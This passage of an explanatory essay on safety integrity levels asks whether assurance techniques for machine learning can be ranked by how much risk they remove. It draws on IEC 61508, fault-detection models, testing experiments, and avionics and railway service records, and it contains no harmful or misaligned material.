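# Can techniques for assuring machine learning be ordered by how much risk they remove?

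## What integrity levels ask of assurance techniques

Engineers assign an integrity level to a safety function, such as an emergency brake or the automatic shutdown of a chemical plant, to specify how dependable it must be. Many industries have adapted the levels in IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), from SIL 1, the lowest, to SIL 4, the highest. For software, a higher level also means that developers should use stronger techniques to prevent and find defects.

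A regulator who wants similar rules for machine learning has to write requirements of the form "at level 3, do X as well", where X might be a month of hostile testing by outsiders or a mathematical proof about part of the system. To justify such a requirement, the regulator needs to know how much less often the system will do harm if its developers do X. Without even a rough estimate, nobody can tell whether X belongs at level 3 or level 1, or whether a developer who offers Y instead has offered an adequate substitute.

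### From a hazard to a level

Analysts derive a SIL from a hazard, a condition that can lead to harm. They estimate how often the harm would occur with no safety function in place and decide what frequency they can tolerate. The safety function must reduce the estimated frequency to the tolerable one. In an invented example, a reactor's pressure runs away once in ten years, and only an automatic shutdown can stop the vessel from bursting. If the tolerable frequency of a burst is once in 20,000 years, the shutdown must cut the frequency by a factor of 2,000. It can therefore fail on no more than one demand in 2,000, a probability of 0.0005, which corresponds to SIL 3.

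A shutdown of this kind does nothing until something goes wrong. Other functions, such as controlling a machine's speed, work all the time, and IEC counts their dangerous failures per hour. The dividing line between the two kinds of function is about one demand a year.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand (rarely used functions) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) |
|---|---|---|
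| SIL 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 4 | 0.0001 to 0.00001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |

Each level is ten times stricter than the one below it. A rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour means one dangerous failure in about eleven years of continuous running, and 10⁻⁹ means one in about 114,000 years. In *Issues in Safety Assurance*, the software engineer Martyn Thomas (2003) questioned the pairing of the two columns. He asked why a function that is rarely used, can be retested exhaustively and needs to reach only 10⁻⁵ failures per demand should share a level with one that is constantly challenged and must reach 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. He wanted to drop the low-demand scale for software.

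### Random and systematic failure

For hardware, engineers can work with the numbers in the table. Relays wear out and radiation upsets memory cells, and these failures happen to identical parts at different times. An engineer can compute a failure rate by observing enough relays for long enough, then combine the rates of the parts into a figure for the whole system.

Software does not wear out, and engineers call its failures systematic. A systematic failure has a definite cause, which can be removed only by changing the design, the documentation or something similar. Heidy Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, gives the example of a race condition, in which two threads of a program wrongly access the same variable at the same time. Every copy of the program has this flaw from the start, and replacing the computer does not remove it.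 Khlaaf argues that measuring software as if it failed at random is technically infeasible and draws attention away from the design problems that cause the failures.

Systematic failures can still have a rate, because the inputs that trigger them occur with some frequency in use, but that rate is hard to learn beforehand. Thomas judged that even heroic amounts of testing are unlikely to demonstrate a rate below 10⁻⁴ failures per hour at 99% confidence. That is ten times the highest rate SIL 1 allows.

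Bishop (2005), in *SILs and Software*, traces integrity levels to guidelines on programmable electronics from Britain's Health and Safety Executive. Engineers there thought they could not treat software failures as probabilities, so they used integrity levels instead. The IEC later tied failure-rate targets to the levels. A safety integrity level (SIL) thus came to mean both the required behavior of a safety function and a set of methods for writing its software.

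Peter Ladkin, a safety specialist, described the arrangement in a mailing-list message that Morgan (2020) quotes, with some scorn for the standard, in *What do we know about software reliability?* Ladkin stressed that IEC deliberately attaches no probability to systematic failure. Instead, it grades components by "systematic capability". A SIL 3 function may use a component of capability 3 but not one of capability 2. Roughly, developers can claim a higher capability if they used more of the techniques on a list. Ladkin found the general idea "sort of right" but the practice too much like box-ticking, because teams are asked whether they used formal methods but not how or for what.

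### What the lists look like

IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997), the final draft of the first edition's software part, has a page of tables for each stage of development.

| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional and black-box testing | highly recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended |
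| Static analysis (study of the code without running it) | recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended |
| Probabilistic testing | no view | recommended | recommended | highly recommended |
| Formal proof | no view | recommended | recommended | highly recommended |
| Artificial intelligence for correcting faults | no view | not recommended | not recommended | not recommended |

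A developer who skips a technique that IEC highly recommends, or uses one that it advises against, must write down the reason and agree on it with the assessor.

According to IEC, a highly recommended technique is, other things being equal, more effective than a recommended one at keeping systematic faults out of software or controlling those that remain. The grades therefore rank techniques by effectiveness but do not quantify the differences. IEC also conceded that it could give no algorithm for combining techniques that would be correct for any given application, and that choosing from the tables does not by itself guarantee the required integrity. An assessor should also consider whether the developers fully understand their methods and whether the methods suit the problem.

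A regulator who wants to say "at level 3, do X as well" will find surprisingly little basis for it in IEC's tables. The main table for software verification has the same entries for SIL 2 and SIL 3, although the permitted failure rate falls tenfold. The differences are in the more detailed tables below it, where, for example, symbolic execution (running a program on symbols instead of actual values) rises from recommended to highly recommended.

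Other industries grade in much the same way. Aviation developers who follow DO-178C assign each software component a level from E, where a failure has no effect on safety, to A, where it could kill many people. Car makers who follow ISO 26262 use four automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A, the least stringent, to D. Standards committees do not always agree on the order of techniques, though. Graydon notes in *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic* that ISO 26262's list of techniques for checking a software architecture highly recommends control flow analysis and data flow analysis but only recommends formal verification, even though the first two are also formal analyses.

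The US Mine Safety and Health Administration and National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health set three integrity levels for mining machinery in *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems* (2001). They warned against defining more levels than the available verification methods can tell apart. Their guidance requires code review at every level, control flow analysis from level 2 and random testing only at level 3, but merely recommends formal analysis, even at level 3. The agencies added that some methods are better than others at detecting particular kinds of defect, so developers should choose methods based on the defects they are worried about. This complicates any single ranking, because if static analysis catches one sort of flaw and stress testing another, which removes more risk depends on the flaws a given system has.

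Bishop is blunter: he finds "no technical basis" for the link between the recommended techniques and the failure rates that the levels imply. He does offer a way to see how much the techniques would have to deliver. Suppose a program starts out with *N* dangerous faults, testers run it for *T* hours under realistic and unchanging conditions, and developers fix each fault the first time it causes a failure. A fault that shows itself often will almost certainly be gone by the end, and a fault that hardly ever shows itself adds little to the failure rate. The worst case lies in between, at faults that would appear about once in *T* hours, and it sets a ceiling on the failure rate *λ* after testing:

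*λ* ≤ *N* / (*eT*), where *e* is about 2.718.

With 10,000 hours of testing, a limit of 10⁻⁵ failures per hour (SIL 1) allows *N* to be at most 0.27. This fraction of a fault can be read as a probability, so the developers need to be at least 73% sure that the program had no dangerous faults when testing began. For SIL 4, *N* can be at most 0.0003, so they need to be at least 99.97% sure. Each higher level requires extra techniques that cut the number of dangerous faults by a factor of ten, but Bishop admits that it is not easy to determine how large a cut any of them achieves in practice.

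A list of techniques also can't guarantee a failure rate without reference to the program developers apply it to, because larger programs tend to contain more faults. According to Bishop, good commercial practice leaves about three faults per thousand lines of code, so the same techniques might leave three faults in a program of a thousand lines and 3,000 in one of a million.

### Two beliefs behind every list

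Thomas pointed out that anyone who recommends stronger methods more highly at higher safety integrity levels (SILs) must believe that those methods lead to fewer failures and that their cost is not justified at lower levels. He doubted both claims and concluded that the industry should abandon SILs.

He saw little evidence that many of the recommended methods reduce failures. Whether they do can be checked against records of systems in service. He also cited the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's observation that avoiding errors makes software cheaper, and several projects that had achieved much lower defect rates and saved money. If a method both removes defects and pays for itself, developers should use it at every integrity level.

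A regulator therefore needs a graded rule only for techniques that are effective but too expensive to require for low-risk systems. If an automated test suite costs almost nothing to rerun, there is no obvious reason to require it only at level 3. A proof that takes months of specialist work might be required only at that level, provided somebody can show that it reduces failures.

### What there is to check in a trained model

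A trained model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Engineers write the code that defines the function's form. They also write the optimization procedure, which sets the weights so that the function's outputs fit a body of examples or earn high scores. Nobody writes the rule the trained model uses to tell a pedestrian from a shadow, so when it gets pedestrians wrong, engineers can't point to a faulty line of code. They identify the defect by the inputs on which the model fails.

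Such failures are systematic in IEC's sense, since every copy of the model shares the same weights. Many language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that produces a harmful answer today may produce a harmless one tomorrow. But the cause is still in the weights, so replacing the computer doesn't remove it.

The techniques for assuring such models fall into four families, according to what they act on.

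- **Evaluations** act on behavior. Testers feed chosen inputs to the model and judge what comes out. The family takes in benchmarks, stress tests and red-teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that bring out harmful behavior. (Khlaaf objects to that last term. In computer security a red team stages an attack to test how well an organization detects and answers it, and she thinks that probing a language model for bad outputs is closer to ordinary stress testing.)
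- **Interpretability checks** act on the model's internal computations, or on explanations derived from them. The analyst wants to know why the model gives an answer, which may expose a bad reason behind a good result.
- **Data controls** act on the training data. Developers filter out unwanted material, check labels, or guard the data against tampering.
- **Formal verification** acts on the trained function as a mathematical object. The analyst proves that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set.

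These activities reduce risk in different ways. Evaluations and interpretability checks reveal defects, data controls prevent them, and a proof establishes that a certain defect is absent within the set of inputs it covers. These roles overlap. A label check helps prevent errors in the model by revealing errors in the data, and a failed attempt at a proof may reveal a defect, as a test would, by turning up an input that violates the property being proved.

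Finding a defect removes no risk until someone fixes it or withholds the system. If testers discover that a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous dose and the company releases it anyway, patients are no safer. Developers can often fix ordinary software by changing a few lines. To fix a model, they may retrain it or put a filter around it, and they then have to check whether the fix worked and whether it affected anything else. Any risk reduction credited to an evaluation is therefore partly due to the people who acted on it.

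An evaluation that finds no problems and a successful proof both leave the system unchanged, but they affect the decision to release it by changing what people know. Data controls alter the model even if nobody examines the result, although nobody then knows by how much. A regulator who compares a data filter with a test by "risk removed" therefore has to specify what happens after the test.

### Why the old grades do not carry over

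Khlaaf argues that many of the techniques behind software integrity levels, including static analysis, formal verification and comprehensive testing, do not transfer to machine learning. If she is right, a regulator could not simply reuse the existing tables, with formal proof at the top level and testing at every level. She says these techniques all assume that engineers can determine what a system does by how they design and implement it. A model's design determines how it learns, but not what it will learn, so developers can follow every recommended practice for the training code and still end up with a model that behaves badly.

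She still sees value in those practices because bugs in the surrounding software can affect the model's behavior. She mentions a case in which a single invalid number (the "not a number" value that results from an undefined calculation) led to uncontrolled acceleration. For the model itself, she wants formal methods to cover the lineage of the data as well as system design.

The argument is most convincing for techniques that examine what engineers wrote. A rule on module size or a design review concerns text that reveals little about what the weights encode. Coverage measures also lose much of their value. Testers of conventional code measure the share of statements their tests execute, but many neural networks perform the same arithmetic on every input, so a test with one photograph can execute every statement and establish almost nothing.

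That argument is less convincing for techniques that examine only the finished product. Black-box testing requires no knowledge of how the system was built, and a proof about a trained network can start from its weights rather than its design. In March 2023, Khlaaf already allowed that equivalent techniques were "yet to be developed or still underway", though arXiv posted her paper only in June 2026. But a technique's grade does not carry over to machine learning. IEC's committee placed formal proof at the top for programs whose intended behavior someone had specified. Nobody has a complete specification for a model that recognizes pedestrians, so a proof covers some narrower property, and its value has to be established again.

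Khlaaf raises a further difficulty that comes before any choice of technique. Deriving an integrity level requires setting a tolerable risk and estimating how often the system would fail, and she holds that nobody can yet quantify the failures of machine-learning models as engineers do for control systems. The problem is worse for general-purpose models because they have no fixed use. She proposes borrowing a concept from automated driving, the operational design domain, which describes the conditions under which a system is supposed to work properly. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may be unsafe in a city or in snow, and she would likewise have developers assess a language model separately for each application.

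IEC has so far only partly addressed the problem. Voting on the third edition of the standard's general part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on November 13, 2026. The revision clarifies how the scope covers artificial intelligence, but the related requirements go no further than hazard and risk analysis, and it refers to outside guidance for the rest. That part gives developers a method for deriving an integrity level, but to find out which techniques the level calls for, they must consult lists that other committees have written for machine learning.

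## What ranking techniques by risk removed would require

Grading assurance techniques by effectiveness requires a measure that works for all of them. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, developed most of such a measure for conventional software. They asked how applying a technique and removing the faults it finds changes a program's failure probability. Their mathematics doesn't refer to lines of code, so it can also describe a trained model, whose defects are sets of inputs.

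### The remaining failure fraction

Start with a list of all the defects a system might have, numbered *i* = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each one contributes an amount *q*ᵢ to the probability that the system fails the next time somebody uses it. This contribution is the probability that the system has the defect, multiplied by the probability that an input from actual use triggers it. If one system in ten has a certain defect and one input in a thousand triggers it, the defect contributes 1 in 10,000. Littlewood and colleagues assume that no input triggers more than one defect, so the contributions add up to the total failure probability:

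*Q* = *q*₁ + *q*₂ + *q*₃ + …

Now somebody applies technique A. For each defect, A has a miss probability *a*ᵢ, the chance that one application fails to find defect *i*. One application is a fixed amount of work, such as a thousand random tests or a day of code reading by one analyst. Developers remove every defect that A finds, so defect *i* can cause failures afterward only if A missed it. Its average contribution falls from *q*ᵢ to *a*ᵢ*q*ᵢ, and the new failure probability is

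*Q*(after A) = *a*₁*q*₁ + *a*₂*q*₂ + *a*₃*q*₃ + …

Divide both sides by *Q*, and write *w*ᵢ for *q*ᵢ/*Q*, the share of the original failure probability that comes from defect *i*:

*Q*(after A) / *Q* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + *w*₃*a*₃ + …

The right-hand side is the remaining failure fraction, which is the average of A's miss probabilities, weighted by how many failures each defect causes. If the fraction is 0.3, the system fails 30% as often as it did before. A technique on its own would need a fraction of 0.1 or less to justify moving up one integrity level, because each level is a tenfold step.

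The miss probabilities describe the technique, but the weights *w*ᵢ describe the system and how people use it. A technique's effectiveness therefore depends on the mix of defects and can't be given as a single number.

### Finding more defects can leave more failures

Ranking techniques by the number of defects they find, without weighting the defects, can mislead when some defects cause many more failures than others. In *Subsumption, Correctness and Relative Correctness*, AlBlwi, Marsit and colleagues (2024) note that virtually all existing measures of a test suite's quality score it higher for detecting faults. They suggest that its ability to expose failures may be a better criterion. In this invented example, a system has two defects and there are two techniques for finding them.

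| | Misses the large defect (90 failures per million uses) | Misses the small defect (10 failures per million uses) | Defects found, on average | Failures left per million uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technique X | 80% of the time | 5% of the time | 1.15 | 72.5 |
| Technique Y | 20% of the time | 90% of the time | 0.90 | 27 |

X finds more defects than Y, but the system it leaves behind fails almost three times as often.

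Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) studied this problem for two styles of testing in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*. Debug testers look for inputs that they expect to cause failures. Operational testers draw inputs at random from the operational profile, the distribution of inputs the program receives in use. If a single test has probability *d* of triggering a defect, then *t* independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − *d*)ᵗ. In operational testing, *d* equals the defect's failure probability in use, so the most damaging defects tend to be found first. Debug testers can do much better if they have good intuition about where the large defects are. If they don't, they may find and fix one problem after another while the program hardly gets more reliable, which Frankl and colleagues call the "debugger's nightmare".

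The number of tests matters too. Frankl and colleagues constructed a program with one defect that causes a failure once in 1,000 uses and 19 defects that each cause one once in 10,000. Their debug testers are good at finding the large defect but very poor at finding the small ones. After 400 tests, operational testing is more likely to have found at least one defect (69% against 64%), but debug testing leaves a slightly lower failure probability (0.00226 against 0.00250). The two failure probabilities are equal at about 1,318 tests. After 10,000, operational testing has reduced the failure probability to 0.0007, while debug testing has got no lower than 0.0019. The case is contrived, as they admit, and the early differences are tiny. Still, ranking these two methods without stating the number of tests would be meaningless.

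Much testing of neural networks is debug testing in this sense. Testers search for adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly so that the network gets them wrong. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, warn that testers are likely to waste their budget on examples that are unrealistic or very rare in use. They propose searching for those that users are relatively likely to encounter. By contrast, *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021) reports that purely operational testing gives a good estimate of a network's accuracy but reveals few wrong predictions, so developers need separate tests to find things to fix.

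### From failures to risk

So far every failure counts the same. Frankl and colleagues left severity out on purpose and noted that their results could be applied to one severity class at a time. With figures for harm, one can also put severity directly into the weights by multiplying each *q*ᵢ by *s*ᵢ, the average harm per failure from defect *i*, and setting *v*ᵢ to the defect's share of the total.

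This can change the ranking. Suppose that in the two-defect example, each failure from the small defect does 50 times as much harm as one from the large defect. The system then starts with 90 + 500 = 590 units of harm per million uses. X leaves 72 + 25 = 97 units and Y leaves 18 + 450 = 468, so X is now much better, even though Y leaves fewer failures. X ranks higher whenever the small defect's failures are more than about 6.4 times as harmful as the large defect's.

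Littlewood and colleagues also assume that developers always remove what they find. To drop this assumption, let *r*ᵢ be the fraction of defect *i*'s risk that is left after an attempted repair: 0 if the repair works perfectly and 1 if it does nothing. Let *n* be the new risk that repairs introduce, as a fraction of the original total. Adding up over all defects,

remaining risk fraction = Σ *v*ᵢ [*a*ᵢ + (1 − *a*ᵢ)*r*ᵢ] + *n*.

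Even a technique that never misses anything leaves a risk of Σ *v*ᵢ*r*ᵢ + *n*. If repairs are poor, better detection removes little extra risk, and if *n* is large enough, testing and repair together make the system more dangerous than it was before.

For neural networks, *n* can be substantial. A common remedy for adversarial examples is adversarial training, which means training the network on altered inputs so that it learns to resist them. *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning* (2022) compares networks trained with and without it. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs, adversarial training lowered average accuracy on ordinary test images from 88.28% to 76.42%, roughly doubling the error rate. Accuracy did not fall on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits. Whether adversarial training lowers total risk on photographs depends on how often altered images occur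 in use and how much harm each kind of error does.

Frankl and colleagues argue that a defect, or fault, is not a precise thing even in conventional software. Many different changes to a program can cure the same failure, and two teams who debug the same program may end up with different lists of faults. They prefer to speak of failure regions, each a set of inputs on which the program fails and which a particular change puts right. The effect of testing then depends on which failures the testers happen to see, which fix they try and how well it works. For simplicity, Frankl and colleagues still assume that everyone responds to a given failure with the same perfect fix. That assumption is generous for ordinary code and even more so for a trained model, because retraining can change the model's answers to inputs unrelated to the original failure.

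### A ranking that reverses

Littlewood and colleagues applied their model to an experiment with railway signalling software. Psychologists had visited signalling contractors and noticed that people who read code tended to find different faults from people who ran tests. To study this under controlled conditions, they recruited 88 computer science students, taught them the principles of signalling, and trained half of them to check code and half to test it. Each student then examined two simulated signalling programs, each with eight planted faults taken from those found at the contractors. After some exclusions, 27 checkers and 36 testers remained.

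Some of the faults involved "train subroutes", the permitted movements of trains over sections of track. Engineers use a rule to turn these movements into machine-readable labels. They make mistakes when they write the labels and, more seriously, when they check labels others have written.

| | Missed by code checkers | Missed by testers |
|---|---|---|
| Subroute faults (4 of 16) | 70.4% | 29.2% |
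| Other faults (12 of 16) | 33.3% | 54.6% |

Let *s* be the share of subroute faults in a program. Then the fractions of faults left are

checking: 0.704*s* + 0.333(1 − *s*) = 0.333 + 0.371*s*

testing: 0.292*s* + 0.546(1 − *s*) = 0.546 − 0.254*s*

In the experiment, 25% of the faults concerned subroutes (*s* = 0.25), and checking did better than testing, leaving 42.6% of the faults compared with 48.3%. The two fractions are equal when 0.625*s* = 0.213, or *s* ≈ 0.34, so testing is better in a program where more than about 34% of the faults concern subroutes. For *s* = 0.5, Littlewood and colleagues calculated that checking leaves 51.9% and testing 41.9%.

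A shift from 25% to 34% is small. If two more of the 16 faults were subroute faults, the ranking would reverse. The 34% threshold is also uncertain, because the subroute figures come from only four faults and the participants were students. Results also varied within each class, which the averages don't show. For example, 78% of the checkers missed one of the "other" faults, but only 28% of the testers did. Each technique did better on eight of the 16 faults.

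These percentages also count every fault equally, but calculating the remaining failure fraction requires each fault's share of the failures, which the experiment does not provide. If subroute faults caused failures a little over one and a half times as often as the others, they would account for more than 34% of failures despite being only a quarter of the faults. Testing would then deliver the more reliable program. The experiment therefore cannot establish which technique would do more for a real signalling system.

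### Rankings that hold for every mix

Some rankings do not depend on the weights. Write *b*ᵢ for technique B's miss probabilities. The difference between the two remaining failure fractions is

*w*₁(*a*₁ − *b*₁) + *w*₂(*a*₂ − *b*₂) + *w*₃(*a*₃ − *b*₃) + …

If A misses no defect more often than B does, none of these terms is positive, so A leaves no more failures than B whatever the weights are. But if A misses even one defect more often, B is better for a system in which that defect causes nearly all the failures. A is therefore at least as good as B for every mix of defects only if it misses none of them more often. The same holds for risk, provided that repairs work equally well after either technique.

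This condition produces a partial order, which ranks some pairs of techniques and leaves others unranked until somebody supplies the weights. For example, running two thousand random tests is at least as good as running only the first thousand. The condition does not rank code checking against testing in the railway experiment.

Such an ordering may rank few pairs of techniques. In his slides *Comparing test sets and criteria in the presence of hypotheses*, Hierons considers when one set of tests is never worse than another at exposing a faulty program. If the program could be any computable function, this happens only when the first set contains every test in the second. He also points out that no two practical rules for choosing tests can be compared this way if a set that satisfies a rule still satisfies it after tests are added. To get a ranking, testers must assume something about which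 defects are likely.

Assigning stricter testing criteria to higher integrity levels, as a committee might, does not necessarily rank them by how much risk they remove either. One criterion subsumes another if every set of tests that satisfies it also satisfies the other. For example, tests that take every branch of an ordinary program also execute every statement. Frankl and Weyuker (1993) showed in *A formal analysis of the fault-detecting ability of testing methods* that a criterion can subsume another without being better at detecting faults. Some testers can meet the stricter criterion with inputs that miss a defect, while others meet only the weaker one with inputs that expose it.

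An integrity level sets a limit, while the remaining failure fraction is an average, so the technique that leaves the lower average can be less likely to meet the level. In another example from Frankl and colleagues, a program has one defect with a failure probability of 0.01 and five with 0.001 each, and the target is a total of at most 0.01. Over six tests, debug testers have an even chance of finding each small defect but only a 1% chance of finding the large one. They find at least one defect 97% of the time, against 9% for operational testers, and leave a lower failure probability on average (0.0124 against 0.0144). But they meet the target only 4.1% of the time, against 5.8% for operational testers.

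Pizza and Strigini (1998), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs*, found a similar pattern when they modeled a population of programs with varying defects. Their debug testers were equally likely to find large and small defects. After 16,384 tests, debug and operational testing had both cut the average failure probability to about a ninth of its starting value. But a tenth of the debug-tested programs still contained a large defect, while practically none of the operationally tested ones did. With twice as many tests, debug testing achieved a much lower average failure probability than operational testing, but 1.2% of its programs still had a large defect. A regulator who cares about the worst systems on the market might sensibly prefer operational testing despite its worse average. Pizza and Strigini suspect that operational testing keeps this advantage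 unless debug testing is better for every possible failure region.

Evaluations that lead to a decision about release instead of a repair raise a parallel problem. In *Comparison of Experiments*, the statistician David Blackwell (1951) studied a definition by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman of when one experiment is more informative than another. A decision-maker must be able to achieve any risk with the more informative experiment that she could achieve with the other, for every possible way of scoring the consequences. This is also a partial order. If one evaluation is better at revealing dangerous medical advice and another at revealing help with hacking, which evaluation is more useful depends on how much harm the advice and the hacking would do.

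### What a technique adds to the others

A rule of the form "at level 3, do X as well" applies to developers who have already used the level 2 techniques, so the relevant measure is how much risk X removes after those techniques. Littlewood and colleagues' model also covers this case.

Suppose two people apply technique A separately, and each has a probability *a*ᵢ of missing defect *i*. Both miss it with probability *a*ᵢ². The remaining failure fraction is the weighted average of *a*ᵢ², which equals the square of the average miss probability plus the variance of the miss probabilities across defects. Because a variance is never negative, two rounds leave at least as large a fraction as multiplying their separate fractions would give, and the two are equal only if A finds every defect with equal ease. A defect that survives the first round is probably one that A is bad at finding, so the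 second round is likely to miss it too.

With two different techniques, the remaining fraction is the average of *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ, which equals the product of the two averages plus the covariance of *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ. The covariance is negative when A tends to miss the defects that B tends to find, and the remaining fraction is then smaller than the independence estimate. In the second railway program, 15% of checkers and 94% of testers missed one fault, while 81% of checkers and 28% of testers missed another.

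| Second railway program | Share of faults left | Estimate from assuming independence |
|---|---|---|
| Two rounds of checking | 25.3% | about 19% |
| Two rounds of testing | 32.9% | about 24% |
| One round of each | 17.9% | about 22% |

Littlewood and colleagues calculated these shares from individual results, assuming that two people who work separately miss any given fault independently. In the first program the covariance was slightly positive, so one round each of checking and testing left 19.9% of the faults instead of the expected 19.4%. That was still fewer than two rounds of checking (23.5%) or two rounds of testing (28.2%) left. Over both programs together, one round of each left 18.9%. If all the faults caused equally many failures, even the two techniques together would not have been enough to gain one integrity level.

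The table also shows that checking is stronger than testing when each is used alone on this program, leaving 44.0% of the faults rather than 49.3%. But after one round of checking, a round of testing leaves 41% of the remaining faults (17.9/44.0), while a second round of checking leaves 58% (25.3/44.0). Testing is therefore the better technique to add after checking, which a committee writing graded rules would miss if it graded each technique separately.

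Diversity is not always worth having. In the two-defect example, X and Y have strongly opposed weaknesses, but one round of each leaves about 14.9 failures per million uses, while two rounds of Y leave 11.7, because X is so bad at finding the large defect. Littlewood and colleagues proved that if two rounds of A are as effective as two rounds of B, one round of each is more effective than either. With more techniques and similar conditions, spreading the effort as evenly as possible is best. A manager could try to make the techniques equally effective by giving the weaker one more time.

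In their own calculation for a program with 50% subroute faults, two rounds of testing come out narrowly ahead of one round of each (19.2% of faults left against 19.4%). This apparent counterexample could easily be due to the use of class averages, which make repetition look better than it is because they ignore variation within each class. At the original 25% share, class averages put two rounds of testing at 24.5% of faults left, when the fault-by-fault figure was 30.6%.

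Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, raise the same issue for methods of training AI systems not to cause harm. Suppose disaster happens only if ten protections all fail, and each fails 10% of the time. If they fail independently, the chance of disaster is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, it is still 10%, and nine of the ten protections add nothing. Dung and Mai rated seven methods against seven conditions that might defeat them. They concluded that three methods that are easy to use with today's models share almost all their weaknesses. One of these is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its training. Dung and Mai based their own ratings on argument and judgment, so covariance can't be calculated from them, but experimenters can measure overlap between techniques by planting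 defects in models.

### The quantities a ranking needs

Engineers have estimated some of these quantities for conventional software. Bloomfield and Guerra, in *Process Modelling to Support Dependability Arguments*, treated each review or test in a project as a barrier that stops a certain fraction of each type of fault. In one safety-critical program of about 1,500 lines, they found that code and design reviews caught at most 29% to 32% of the faults. Most published figures for such reviews were between 70% and 90%. Bloomfield and Guerra could not say whether the reviewers were less rigorous or the real-time software was harder to review. Either way, they could infer little about a technique's miss probability from its name.

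Their predictions of the total number of remaining faults were better. Models that used general industry data gave results within a factor of two to three of those from models fitted to the project's own records. For a second project at the same company, the middle of the predicted range was about four faults, and users had found five. Estimates this good would be useful, since integrity levels lie much further apart. But these were fault counts, and Bloomfield and Guerra converted them into failure rates with the worst-case bound that Bishop uses. They also found that if all the barriers become somewhat better or worse, the number of faults detected during development hardly changes, while the number left over changes a lot. Developers therefore cannot judge a technique by how many faults they found with it.

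To rank techniques for a particular kind of machine-learning system, a committee would need to know:

- which classes of defect such systems have, and what share of failures each class causes in use. This requires an operational profile, which *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) says assessors should model explicitly;
- how much harm a failure of each class does on average;
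- how often each technique misses each class, for a stated amount of work;
- how much of the risk repairs leave behind, and how much they add;
- how often a technique misses the same defects as the techniques that developers must already use;
- how widely the results vary from one system to another.

If one technique misses less than another in every class and repairs are equally good, the committee can rank the two without knowing the shares or the harms. The committee still needs the shares and harms to work out how much better the first technique is, and so whether it is worth requiring at a higher level.

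## What records of systems in service show

Service records show how often a system fails after developers have applied a technique, which is one of the two rates needed to calculate the remaining failure fraction. Because the records cover real failures over a known amount of real use, each defect counts in proportion to how often users run into it. The other rate is how often the same system would have failed without the technique, which its service records can't show. To estimate that rate, analysts have to find other systems whose developers did less to assure them, and argue that the systems are otherwise alike.

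Conventional software offers the most material, because developers have worked to graded levels for decades.

### Avionics code at the two highest levels

*Air vehicle Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learnt* (German and Mooney, 2001) reviews the UK Ministry of Defence's experience of commissioning static analysis of the software in its military aircraft. The programs ranged from about 3,000 to 300,000 lines and handled functions such as flight control, engine control and anti-skid braking. Most of the analysis was retrospective, so it found faults that the developers' own testing had missed.

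Thomas reports that analysts examined software written to level A or B of DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, and found one anomaly in every 6 to 60 lines of C. They found one in every 250 lines of SPARK, a restricted form of the Ada language, designed to make proofs possible. They judged that about 1% of the anomalies had safety implications. If that share was the same in every language, C programs had one safety-related anomaly in every 600 to 6,000 lines and SPARK programs one in every 25,000. The safety-related anomalies included warnings that the software failed to send, misleading data on displays, wrong data about the aircraft's direction, and a timing problem that made a system run backwards.

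The analysts found no significant difference in anomaly rates between levels A and B. Thomas concluded that the practices required at the higher level had no effect on defects.

The comparison does not fully support that conclusion. Level A mainly adds a requirement for stricter test coverage. If a program acts when the aircraft is on the ground *and* a lever is down, testers have to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Such tests may remove defects that static analysts rarely notice, such as a fault that appears only when the code runs on the aircraft's hardware. Analysts would then count as many anomalies at level A as at level B, even though the level A program failed less often.

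The result could mean either that the extra tests achieve little or that they catch different defects from the ones static analysts catch. A committee deciding whether to require the tests would need to know which is true. The answer matters less for a decision about static analysis, since either way the analysts found many defects that even level A testing had missed.

The study also counted anomalies in delivered code rather than failures in flight. Some anomalies can never cause a failure, and no one knows how often the others would. The study did not compare either level with code written to level C or D, where a difference would be easier to see.

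The gap between C and SPARK is much larger than any gap between levels, but the anomaly counts don't show how much of it is due to the language. A team that chooses SPARK has probably also chosen to write precise specifications and to hire people who can use proof tools, and these choices could explain some of the gap.

### Railway signalling at SIL 4

In *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, Roger Short (2019), a retired engineer, tried to work out directly how often SIL 4 equipment fails. He noted that railways have tens of thousands of signalling devices whose makers claim SIL 4. Many are interlockings, which stop signallers from setting conflicting routes for trains. Others are the onboard parts of the European Rail Traffic Management System (ERTMS). For SIL 4, the standards suggest 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ unsafe failures per hour.

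The calculation starts with exposure, which Short pieced together mostly from manufacturers' data sheets.

| Equipment | Number in service | Equipment-hours |
|---|---|---|
| ERTMS onboard units | 12,950 vehicles by 2018 | 3.0 × 10⁸ |
| SSI interlockings | about 750 by 2007 | 1.5 × 10⁸ |
| Westrace interlockings | 1,200 by 2014 | 1.5 × 10⁸ |
| LockTrac L90 interlockings | about 400 by 2014 | 0.6 × 10⁸ |
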